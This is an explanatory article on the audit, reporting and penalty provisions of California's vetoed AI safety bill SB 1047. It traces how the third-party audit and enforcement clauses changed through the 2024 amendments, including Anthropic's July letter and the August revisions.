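# The audit, reporting and penalty provisions of California's vetoed SB 1047

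## What SB 1047 required and of whom

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill to regulate the most expensive artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies that train these models to write a plan for preventing a catastrophe, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed the law and their plan. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

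### Authors, sponsors and votes

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on 7 February 2024. *Roll Call*, a page from the state legislation tracker LegiScan, lists four Democrats and no Republicans behind it. In Sacramento a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that promotes it, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their joint response, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers also supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

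The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August. Because the Assembly then passed a changed text, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the bill by 30 to 9 on 29 August.

Press accounts disagree about the Assembly vote in between. The official record is the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August, as corrected that December. It lists 48 members who voted for the bill and 16 who voted against. Another 13 of the 77 members who answered the roll that morning did not vote on it.

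### Which models, and which companies

The text that the two houses passed is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Nearly everything in it hangs on the term "covered model". Until 1 January 2027, a model could become one in either of two ways:

- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication), and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million.
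- A developer made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model, that is, by training it further on additional data, with at least 3 x 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.

In each case the model had to meet both the operations test and the cost test. The developer itself had to reasonably assess the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Its actual spending did not matter, so a firm that trained a model more cheaply in its own data centre still had to use the market price.

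A model could meet one of the bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, without meeting the other. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. If cloud computing cost more than that, any model above 10^26 operations was also above $100 million, so the operation count determined whether the bill covered it. If the price fell to 50 cents, the bill would have covered only models trained with more than 2 x 10^26 operations. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective threshold year by year, even without an amendment.

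From 2027, a state agency was to set both operation counts by regulation. If it missed that deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation, so it could not have extended the bill to a model that cost $5 million to train, however dangerous that model looked.

A "developer" was any individual, company or other nongovernmental body that performed the initial training of a covered model, or that fine-tuned one heavily enough to create a new covered model. The location of its headquarters did not matter. A start-up that built a product on someone else's model, or fine-tuned that model for less than $10 million, was not a developer.

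The original developer kept some responsibility for what others did with its model. The bill defined "covered model derivatives" as unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 x 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 unless it fits one of the other groups. That may well be a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to strip a model of its safeguards, and the bill elsewhere required developers to guard against that kind of change.

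Companies that rent out computing power had smaller duties. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

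### What counted as a critical harm

The bill was aimed at disasters, and its term for them was "critical harm". A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
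- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The Legislature set no number for "mass casualties", and the fourth item leaves courts considerable room for interpretation. Three exclusions narrowed the list. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a published chemistry text would not have put its developer in breach. Harm from combining the model with other software did not count if the model contributed nothing material to that software's ability to do harm. Harm also did not count if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled it.

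### What a developer had to do

The bill placed all the duties an auditor would have checked in a proposed new section 22603 of the Business and Professions Code. Some would have applied before training began, and others before the developer used the model.

- Before training, the developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from attackers with great skill and large resources.
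- It had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under its control. Copies outside its control did not count, so a company that had published its model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off strangers' copies.
- It had to write a "safety and security protocol" and put senior staff in charge of following it.
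- Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it.
- It could not use or release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

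The ban in the last item covered release and any use inside the company other than training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A developer that kept a dangerous model to itself but used it to write the firm's own software would have violated the ban.

The safety protocol mattered most for the audit. In it, the developer had to set out its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, and explain how its tests dealt with later modifications by other people. The developer also had to state the protocol's requirements objectively, in enough detail that it or a third party could "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. Without that clause, an auditor would have had little to check, because a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to verify. Each developer would have written its own protocol, subject to the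 general duties in the section, and the bill did not dictate which tests to run or what result was good enough. The auditor would therefore have assessed the developer against both the law and that protocol.

SB 1047 required a developer to publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol, send the same copy to the Attorney General, and review the protocol every year. The Attorney General could ask to see the full version. The Los Angeles Times described this less exactly, as developers submitting their safety plans to the state attorney general.

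Section 22603 also required developers to make two kinds of report. A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, meaning an event, such as the theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls, that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to file a statement of compliance within 30 days of first putting a model to use and every year after that, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

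Where these duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, they did not apply to the products and services concerned. The bill still covered the same model for every other use.

### What "reasonable care" means

Several of these duties require "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court compares what the defendant did with what a sensible person in the same position would have done, given how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and how hard it was to prevent. A defendant can meet this standard even if harm occurs. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road has taken reasonable care, even if a child runs out and the car cannot stop in time.

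Standards of sensible conduct are much less settled for developers of frontier models than for drivers. The California Legislature therefore listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Having a weaker protocol than its rivals could have counted against a company, but matching them would not have been a complete defence, since a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

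Critics thought even this standard was too demanding, because no developer can be confident that nobody will ever misuse its model. Supporters answered that the standard did not require certainty and that existing law already held AI developers to it. The supporters have the stronger argument about the words "reasonable care", but it is a weaker defense of the ban on use and release. The ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, and the text made no exception for a developer that took every sensible precaution and still ended up with a dangerous model. A court might have read the two standards together, but the bill did not require it to.

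The duties also differed in how far they applied after a model was released. The cybersecurity and shutdown duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm had no such limit. This was probably the most worrying part of the section for a company that publishes its models openly, since it would have had to consider before release what others might do with copies it could never recall.

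### The three state bodies

The Attorney General, California's chief law officer, was to receive the redacted protocols and audit reports, the statements of compliance and the incident reports. The Attorney General could also sue a developer that broke the rules. The bill gave no one else the power to sue for breaches of section 22603, but it did not change people's rights under other laws.

The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have written the detailed rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it would have had to update the two operation thresholds and issue binding requirements for audits. It would also have had to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, consistent with federal guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would not have needed a license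 or other state approval to train or release a model.

The Board of Frontier Models, a new body inside the agency, had to approve those regulations and that guidance before they took effect. The board replaced the Frontier Model Division, a separate regulator proposed in an earlier version of the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It was to have nine members from January 2026. The Governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two members.

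Board members could not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will. They also could not hold a financial interest in any company the board regulated. That would have made the industry seat hard to fill, because the people who knew most about training covered models mostly worked for, and held shares in, the companies that trained them.

### From protocol to lawsuit

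SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training started and, from 1 January 2026, to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with section 22603 and write a report. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could request the full version. The Attorney General could also learn of a problem from an incident report or from an employee, whom the bill protected against retaliation. If any of these sources suggested a breach, the Attorney General could sue, and a judge could order the developer to change its conduct or, in some cases, to pay money.

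## How the audit and penalty clauses were drafted, February to August 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction in February 2024 and the final votes in August, five times in each house, according to the dates at the head of the final bill. By the spring, the bill included a penalty tied to a model's cost but did not require an outside audit. An Assembly committee added an audit requirement in June, and legislators rewrote it in July and again in August.

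### Self-certification in the spring drafts

The spring drafts relied on developers to judge their own models. The 8 April version required each developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", roughly the ability to enable what the final bill calls a critical harm. A developer could meet this test by comparison if the new model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly had no such capability, and would be no more capable in general.

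A model was exempt from most of the other duties if its developer could make the determination. Otherwise, the developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and certify its own compliance with the law every year.

Audits were only a small part of this. The developer had to make sure that its staff followed the protocol, partly by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" let the developer choose the auditor, so its own employees could have done the work. Nobody had to write a report for outsiders.

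Developers would have had to send their certifications to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed the yearly certifications, published a summary of its findings, written safety standards and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could charge developers fees to cover its costs, but it could not sue or fine them.

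The division also had to set up a scheme to accredit outside auditors for three years at a time. These auditors could certify that a developer met the division's standards, but no developer had to hire one. By the version of 5 June, the Legislature had made this explicit by calling the scheme "optional".

The law of perjury gave the certifications some force. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, notes that a developer had to certify its safety determination "under penalty of perjury" and state the basis for it. In the April text, the penalty applied only to that filing. By 5 June it applied to three: the claim that a model was safe enough to be exempt, the certification that followed testing, and the yearly certification of compliance.

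The executive who signed could have been prosecuted for perjury, whereas the civil penalty would have fallen on the company. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The drafts separately excused a developer that made a good-faith error about its exemption, reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill for a coalition of trade associations, still objected to "potential criminal liability". Its worry is easier to understand because the executive had to swear partly to a forecast about a model that did not exist yet.

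The April version also required the Attorney General to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. By June, the bill allowed but did not require the Attorney General to sue after finding a violation.

The 5 June version of the bill changed how the maximum penalty was calculated. In April, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, but the text did not explain how to calculate that cost. The June version applied the same percentages to compute cost alone. If a company spent $100 million on computing power and $40 million on data and software, and a court counted both as development costs, the maximum first penalty would have been $14 million under the April text and $10 million under the June text. The new base was narrower but easier to calculate, and developers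 already had to estimate a model's compute cost to find out whether the bill covered it. The June version also ruled out civil penalties for violations before 1 January 2026.

### The certificate that the Assembly added in June

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June. Its staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set out a long list of amendments, including one that made outside auditing compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have had to "obtain a certificate of compliance from a third party auditor" before using a covered model or a derivative, or making either available to others. The Frontier Model Division would have had to accredit the auditor first.

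The committee's general reason was distrust of self-regulation. Its staff opened the analysis with a letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published that month. The employees argued that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that the companies' own special governance arrangements could not be relied on to correct this. The staff wrote that the bill was meant to strengthen the companies' weak obligations to share what they know about risks. They also pointed out that developers already claimed to carry out risk assessments much like those in the bill. If so, an audit would mostly have tested that claim.

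The Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption for models that developers judged to be safe, by then called the "limited duty exemption", created a "catch-22": a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but needed to train it to find out. The committee agreed that this was confusing, but it abolished the exemption, which was the opposite of what the Chamber wanted. All developers of covered models would have to write a protocol and assess the risks, because the whole bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky.

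The staff described the change to auditing but did not argue for it separately or explain why it should begin in 2028. One likely reason is that the division first had to be set up, write standards and accredit some auditors. Waiting may also have seemed low-risk, since the staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used only about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

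The June clause would have given auditors a great deal of power, because a developer could not lawfully release its model without an auditor's certificate. A critical report from an ordinary audit embarrasses a company and may lead to a lawsuit, but the company can carry on in the meantime. The proposed text included no appeal if an auditor refused a certificate and no exception if too few accredited auditors were available.

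The auditor would also have had to certify compliance with all of section 22603, including its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditor would therefore have had to judge the model's safety as well as the developer's paperwork. The staff insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was true in that no state official would have approved individual models, but a compulsory certificate from a state-accredited auditor would have had much the same effect on a developer's release date as a license.

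The committee recognized that it was making the Frontier Model Division more powerful. The division would now accredit the auditors and, from 2027, adjust the computing thresholds, which would have let it influence which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The amendments therefore placed the division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it to the Government Operations Agency. They also required the executive who signed the yearly certification to explain how he or she had checked it, including the documents and tests he or she relied on.

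Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, and they appeared in the 20 June version. He also promised to rework the enforcement clauses with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was next to hear the bill.

### The yearly audit that replaced it in July

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that the Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July. The next day the California Legislature printed a version without the certificate, which had been in the text for thirteen days.

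In its place, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, still from 1 January 2028, to check its compliance with section 22603. The auditor had to follow "best practices for auditors" and write a report with four parts:

- a detailed assessment of the steps that the developer had taken to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance that the auditor had found, with recommendations for improvement;
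- an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The developer had to attach its most recent report to its yearly certification to the Frontier Model Division, still under penalty of perjury. It did not have to publish the report, and the public would have seen only the division's summary of what it learned from all the certifications.

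This was a much weaker control on releases than the June certificate. A developer could release a model and have its compliance audited months later, and a damning report would not by itself have required the company to withdraw the model. But the auditor had to explain in the report what was wrong, which a certificate did not require, and this would have given the division and the Attorney General information they could act on.

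Legislators also dropped the accreditation scheme. The division would only have issued guidance on conducting audits, so the state would no longer have controlled who could be an auditor. The same version deleted the earlier instruction for developers to audit their own protocols.

The July version replaced the whole enforcement section. It listed the unlawful acts and allowed the Attorney General to sue over any breach and the Labor Commissioner to sue over certain breaches of the whistleblower protections. They could seek the percentage penalty, court orders, damages, punitive damages and legal fees. A new clause voided any contract in which a developer tried to shift its liability onto customers in return for access to its products. The percentages and the use of compute cost did not change.

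### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Three weeks later Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops some of the most powerful AI models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it listed.

Anthropic wrote that AI models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It also supported what it called the bill's "safety core": each developer should have a safety protocol, the public should know how it works, and the developer should have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic had already adopted such a protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had found it a reasonable burden for a company that could afford to train a covered model.

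Anthropic opposed pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any damage has occurred. Under the July text, the state could sue for a large penalty over an inadequate protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, in which people know what works. But it argued that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research, so the state could easily require the wrong ones and leave companies stuck with them.

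Anthropic mainly cited its own experience. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its scaling policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy, then less than a year old, to a product launch. Anthropic also doubted that the Frontier Model Division could do better, because the division's officials would have a broad and vague mandate and no experience building frontier models.

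This is good evidence that detailed rules would have been premature, although it comes from one company with an obvious interest in the outcome. It is weaker evidence that there should be no checks before a disaster, because an outside auditor might have found some of the flaws that Anthropic discovered by trying to apply its policy.

The company proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the protocol was weaker than the industry's best practices or the applicable standards, and that weakness materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

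Anthropic argued that AI developers should be treated differently from other manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the courts do not blame its manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent this. But an AI developer can, at least in principle, train a model to refuse to help. In Anthropic's view, developers therefore have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

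Suppose a developer's protocol includes no test for whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, although all its rivals run such tests. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued as soon as the omission came to light. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would usually have had to wait until harm occurred. If someone then used the model in an attack, the missing test would have counted heavily against the developer in court.

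Anthropic would still have allowed the state to act before any harm in three situations:

- a developer failed to write, publish or implement a safety protocol;
- it made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety.

The word "implement" makes the first item broader than it looks. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic described its proposal as limiting early enforcement to honesty and transparency. But before the state could punish a company for not implementing its protocol, somebody would have to find out what the company's staff had actually done.

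Anthropic's letter did not mention the audit clause, although an audit of whether a company had followed its own protocol would have fitted Anthropic's proposal well. The audit in the July text went further, because it covered everything in section 22603, including whether the protocol provided "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk. The auditor would therefore have had to make the judgments about content that Anthropic wanted to leave to developers.

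Relying on liability after the event has two serious weaknesses. First, a company can lose no more than it owns. If an attack causes $50 billion of damage and the developer is worth $5 billion, the threat of a lawsuit does not make the developer bear the full cost of its carelessness. Second, the threat works only on a company that believes a catastrophe is possible. Anthropic considered it an advantage that honest skeptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but their decision would have put everyone else in peril too.

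In the rest of the letter, Anthropic asked for many other changes. It wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, all mention of perjury and criminal penalties, and the duties on companies that rent out computing power. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because it thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It wanted to loosen the requirement to describe tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms". It also objected to court orders to delete a model. It suggested instead that the developer keep a minimal number of copies under very high security, so that a judge would not destroy an asset that had taken enormous resources to create.

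### The case for acting before harm

Wiener's main reply was a set of amendments on 15 August. The bill's supporters summarized them in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which attributes the changes to productive conversations with people from industry, universities and the open-source community. The overview describes the bill as light-touch legislation that was always meant to leave room for innovation, so its supporters were not defending strict enforcement for its own sake.

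In June, Wiener told the privacy committee that California should learn from the previous decade, when governments let new technologies grow without evaluating or reducing the risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, warned the committee that failing to act could endanger citizens' safety and national security. The committee's staff also quoted the Center for New American Security, a research institute in Washington, which argued that governments will almost certainly be too late if they wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI.

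That last argument answers Anthropic most directly, although it predates the letter. Both sides thought a catastrophe was possible and accepted that companies needed some outside pressure, but they disagreed about which mistake would be harder to undo. Anthropic feared that premature rules would lock in poor safety practices for years, while the supporters feared that no one would have proof a protocol was inadequate until a disaster happened.

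The supporters' argument is stronger for some duties than for others. If nobody knows which tests reveal a dangerous model, a state agency that prescribes tests may do little good. But the state can check whether a company has written a protocol, whether its staff follow it, and whether it has hired an auditor without knowing what makes a model safe, so it could have enforced these duties before any harm occurred.

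### What legislators changed in August, and what they refused

The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave the Government Operations Agency the task of updating the computing thresholds. They also removed the threat of perjury, so the yearly certification became an ordinary signed statement. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" required in the July text, and courts would consider the quality of the protocol, among other factors. Developers would publish a redacted protocol instead of filing the full one with a regulator. The largest penalties would apply only where there was harm or an imminent danger.

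Legislators adopted only part of Anthropic's proposal on fine-tuning. Anthropic had asked that a company become responsible for someone else's model only if it spent $10 million or 10 percent of the model's original cost on fine-tuning it, whichever was greater. The final bill includes only the $10 million threshold. Under Anthropic's proposal, the threshold for a model that had cost $300 million would have been $30 million.

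Legislators refused several other requests:

- The deadline for reporting a safety incident stayed at 72 hours.
- Companies that rent out computing power kept their duty to identify their largest customers.
- The definition of critical harm kept its catch-all category, and it did not gain the exclusion for military and intelligence operations that Anthropic had proposed.
- The requirement to make tests repeatable by outsiders stayed in the bill.
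- The Board of Frontier Models survived and grew from five members to nine.

Most importantly, the state could still seek court orders to enforce the duties in section 22603 before any harm occurred. Anthropic had wanted to limit early enforcement to the three situations it had proposed. Legislators instead limited which remedies were available and left the content of a developer's protocol open to challenge. Anthropic had warned that it might not support the bill if legislators accepted only some of its changes, but it viewed the amended text more favorably in a second letter that August.

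The audit clause became stricter in the same month. On 19 August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave the July version's start date for audits, 2028. The text that the Assembly passed nine days later required audits from 1 January 2026. It also required developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, and it let the agency write binding rules for audits in place of the division's guidance.

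Anthropic had not asked for any of these changes. The new arrangements for the reports probably followed from abolishing the division that was going to read them. The reports would go to the Attorney General and the public instead. The earlier start for audits is harder to explain that way, but it aligned them with the percentage penalties, which since the June drafts had applied to violations from 2026 onward.

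The table compares the main versions. Its last column shows which remedies depended on actual harm or an imminent risk.

| Version | Audit duty | Start date | Who receives reports | Penalty base | Remedies that required harm or imminent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Audits "as appropriate"; no compulsory outside auditor | None | Frontier Model Division (developer's own certifications) | Development cost, excluding labor | Preventive court orders |
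| 5 June | As in April; accreditation of auditors expressly optional | None | Frontier Model Division (developer's own certifications) | Compute cost | Preventive court orders |
| 20 June | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | 1 January 2028 | Frontier Model Division (certificate) | Compute cost | Preventive court orders |
| 3 July | Yearly outside audit | 1 January 2028 | Frontier Model Division (full report) | Compute cost | All injunctive and declaratory relief |
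| Final bill | Yearly outside audit | 1 January 2026 | The public and the Attorney General (redacted report); the Attorney General on request (full report) | Compute cost | Percentage penalty |

### How the harm condition moved from court orders to the penalty

The last column of the table shows a reversal that is easy to miss, partly because the June committee analysis described the bill inaccurately. According to its summary, the Attorney General could obtain court orders and damages only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The summary did not apply this condition to the civil penalty, which it gave as 10 and then 30 percent of development cost, excluding labor.

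The staff had repeated the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April wording almost exactly. That wording was out of date by 18 June, because the 5 June version of the bill had replaced development cost with compute cost.

The summary was also too broad about the harm condition. In the April and 5 June versions, the condition applied only to "preventive relief", which included injunctions, restraining orders and orders to delete a model. Damages and orders for a full shutdown were in a separate paragraph without the condition. A court might still have applied the condition to shutdown orders, which are a kind of injunction, but the text did not explicitly extend it to such orders. The summary was right about the penalty, which required no harm in any version from April to July.

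The California Legislature removed the doubt about shutdowns in the version of 3 July. It applied the condition to all injunctive and declaratory relief, expressly including orders to modify, shut down or delete a model. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires, without an order to act.) A court could grant this relief only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so damage far below $500 million would have been enough. The penalty still had no such condition.

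Both parts of the reversal therefore happened in August. The amendments of 15 August added the condition on the penalty, since the supporters' overview lists a limit on civil penalties for violations that do not result in harm. The Legislature removed the condition on court orders in either the next printed version, of 19 August, or that of 22 August, the only two it printed between the July text and the final votes. The rates did not change, and the law firm Pillsbury (2024) still described the penalty as up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power, and 30 percent for later violations.

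The effect is clearest when a developer refuses to hire an auditor while its model has hurt nobody and poses no imminent danger. Under the July rules, once the audit duty had started, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million for a model with a compute cost of $100 million, but could not have obtained an order to hire an auditor. Under the final bill, the Attorney General could have obtained the order but not the percentage penalty.

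The change removed the large fines for harmless breaches that Anthropic had complained about, but it also would have let judges intervene earlier in how a developer ran its safety program. A court order would have secured a missing audit, which a fine does not do directly. But a developer that expected only an order to comply would have had less reason to hire an auditor before the Attorney General went to court.

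## The annual third-party audit in the final bill

Section 22603(e) of the final bill set out what an outside auditor had to check each year from 1 January 2026 and what the audit report had to contain. But it left several basic questions, including who could work as an auditor, to rules that the Government Operations Agency had yet to write.

### The yearly duty

The audit requirement had no exception for models that their developers considered harmless, or for companies that had only fine-tuned someone else's model. A company that spent $11 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model, and used enough operations to create a new covered model, would have needed its own auditor.

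Read literally, the audit clause would have applied even to a developer that had withdrawn its only covered model. A developer would have had to file the yearly statement of compliance only while the model, or a derivative under the developer's control, remained in use or available for use, but the audit clause had no such condition. The omission was probably an oversight.

The text is also unclear on whether a developer with three covered models would have needed one audit or three. The auditor would have had to examine "compliance with the requirements of this section", which suggests a single audit of the company. But most of the requirements apply to each model separately, so even a single audit would have had to cover all three. The clause sets a date for developers to start hiring auditors but no deadline for an auditor to finish the work.

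### What the auditor would have examined

The audit covered only section 22603 of the bill. It excluded the duties of companies that rent out computing power and the separate section that protected whistleblowers. Auditors therefore had no express duty to check that employees could report dangers anonymously, although the subject might have come up when they assessed the developer's internal controls.

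An auditor could easily have checked compliance with some duties in section 22603 from records, but others would have required a judgment about risk. The bill did not prescribe any evidence for the audit, so the table lists what an auditor could reasonably have requested.

| Duty | Evidence an auditor could use | How much judgment it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety protocol as written | Test logs, approvals, interviews with staff | Little, if the protocol is specific |
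| Redact the published protocol only for permitted reasons | The full and published versions, side by side | Some |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Internal incident records, filings to the Attorney General | Some, mainly about when the developer knew enough to report |
| Protect the model with reasonable cybersecurity | Access controls, results of security tests | A good deal |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Risk assessments, test results, safeguards | A good deal |
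| Do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The same records, and perhaps the model itself | The most |

Supporters of the bill especially counted on the audit to check redactions. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that auditing would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. The auditor would have been able to read the redacted passages, which outside readers of a published protocol could not see, and judge whether they contained trade secrets.

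The bill gave the auditor access to "unredacted materials as necessary" for the audit. This clearly included the full safety protocol and the records of the developer's tests. It is less clear whether it included the model itself, because "materials" usually means documents. The clause does not mention the model, interviews or visits. The bill named nobody to settle disputes about what was necessary, but the right of access was part of section 22603, so an auditor could have listed a refusal as a violation in the audit report.

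The bill made an exception for conflicting federal contracts. So if a contract with a federal agency barred a developer from showing certain files to outsiders, the auditor probably could not have insisted on seeing them.

### What the report had to contain

The final bill kept the four-part audit report from the July text. The first part had to be a "detailed assessment" of the steps the developer had taken to comply.

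The report would also have had to list any violations the auditor identified and any recommendations for improvement. The bill did not limit this to serious violations, so the auditor would have had to report a compliance statement filed two days late as well as a missing test for biological weapons. Readers would have needed the auditor to explain which violations were serious.

The third part dealt with internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. The auditor had to consider whether the senior people in charge of compliance had real power. If a developer's protocol let the head of safety block a release, but emails showed that the chief product officer had twice overruled her, the auditor would have had to report that the protocol did not work, however good it was on paper.

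California's privacy regulator has since taken a similar approach to cybersecurity. Its audit rules focus on whether security controls are in place and effective, not just on whether a company has written policies, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026).

The lead auditor would have had to sign the report and certify the results, which would have tied a named person's reputation to it. A separate paragraph would have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. For example, an auditor who claimed to have read every test record after reading only half would have broken this rule if the difference was material, but one who accidentally misread a table would not have.

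The clause did not require an auditor to warn anyone before the report was ready. An auditor that discovered in March that thieves could easily copy a model could have waited until its autumn report to disclose this. But it might have been free to go to the Attorney General sooner. The whistleblower section prohibited developers from preventing employees from reporting violations, and it defined "employee" to include contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm. An auditor arguably fit that definition, but the bill did not explicitly include auditors.

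### Testing, release and recommendations

The audit would have examined a developer's compliance and internal controls. The bill required the developer, but not the auditor, to test the model. An auditor could have asked to repeat a few of the developer's tests, but an audit based entirely on the developer's own results would also have satisfied the clause.

Compliance with the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have depended on how dangerous the model was. An auditor that had never tested the model could report that the developer's assessment was thorough and that its conclusion followed from its evidence, but could not independently confirm that the conclusion was right.

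Under the final bill, a developer could also have released a model without an auditor's approval, which the June certificate would have required. For example, it could have released a model in February, hired its auditor in October and received the report the following spring, when many of its customers might already have been using a newer model. The report would have been more useful for correcting the developer's practices than for stopping a particular release.

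The bill did not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but ignoring them could have been risky. The officer who signed the next statement of compliance would have had to describe how he or she had verified it and identify any outside parties relied on to validate it. An executive who had just read a list of violations would have found it hard to sign the statement without fixing them. If a disaster followed, the Attorney General could also have cited the report to show that the company knew about the weakness.

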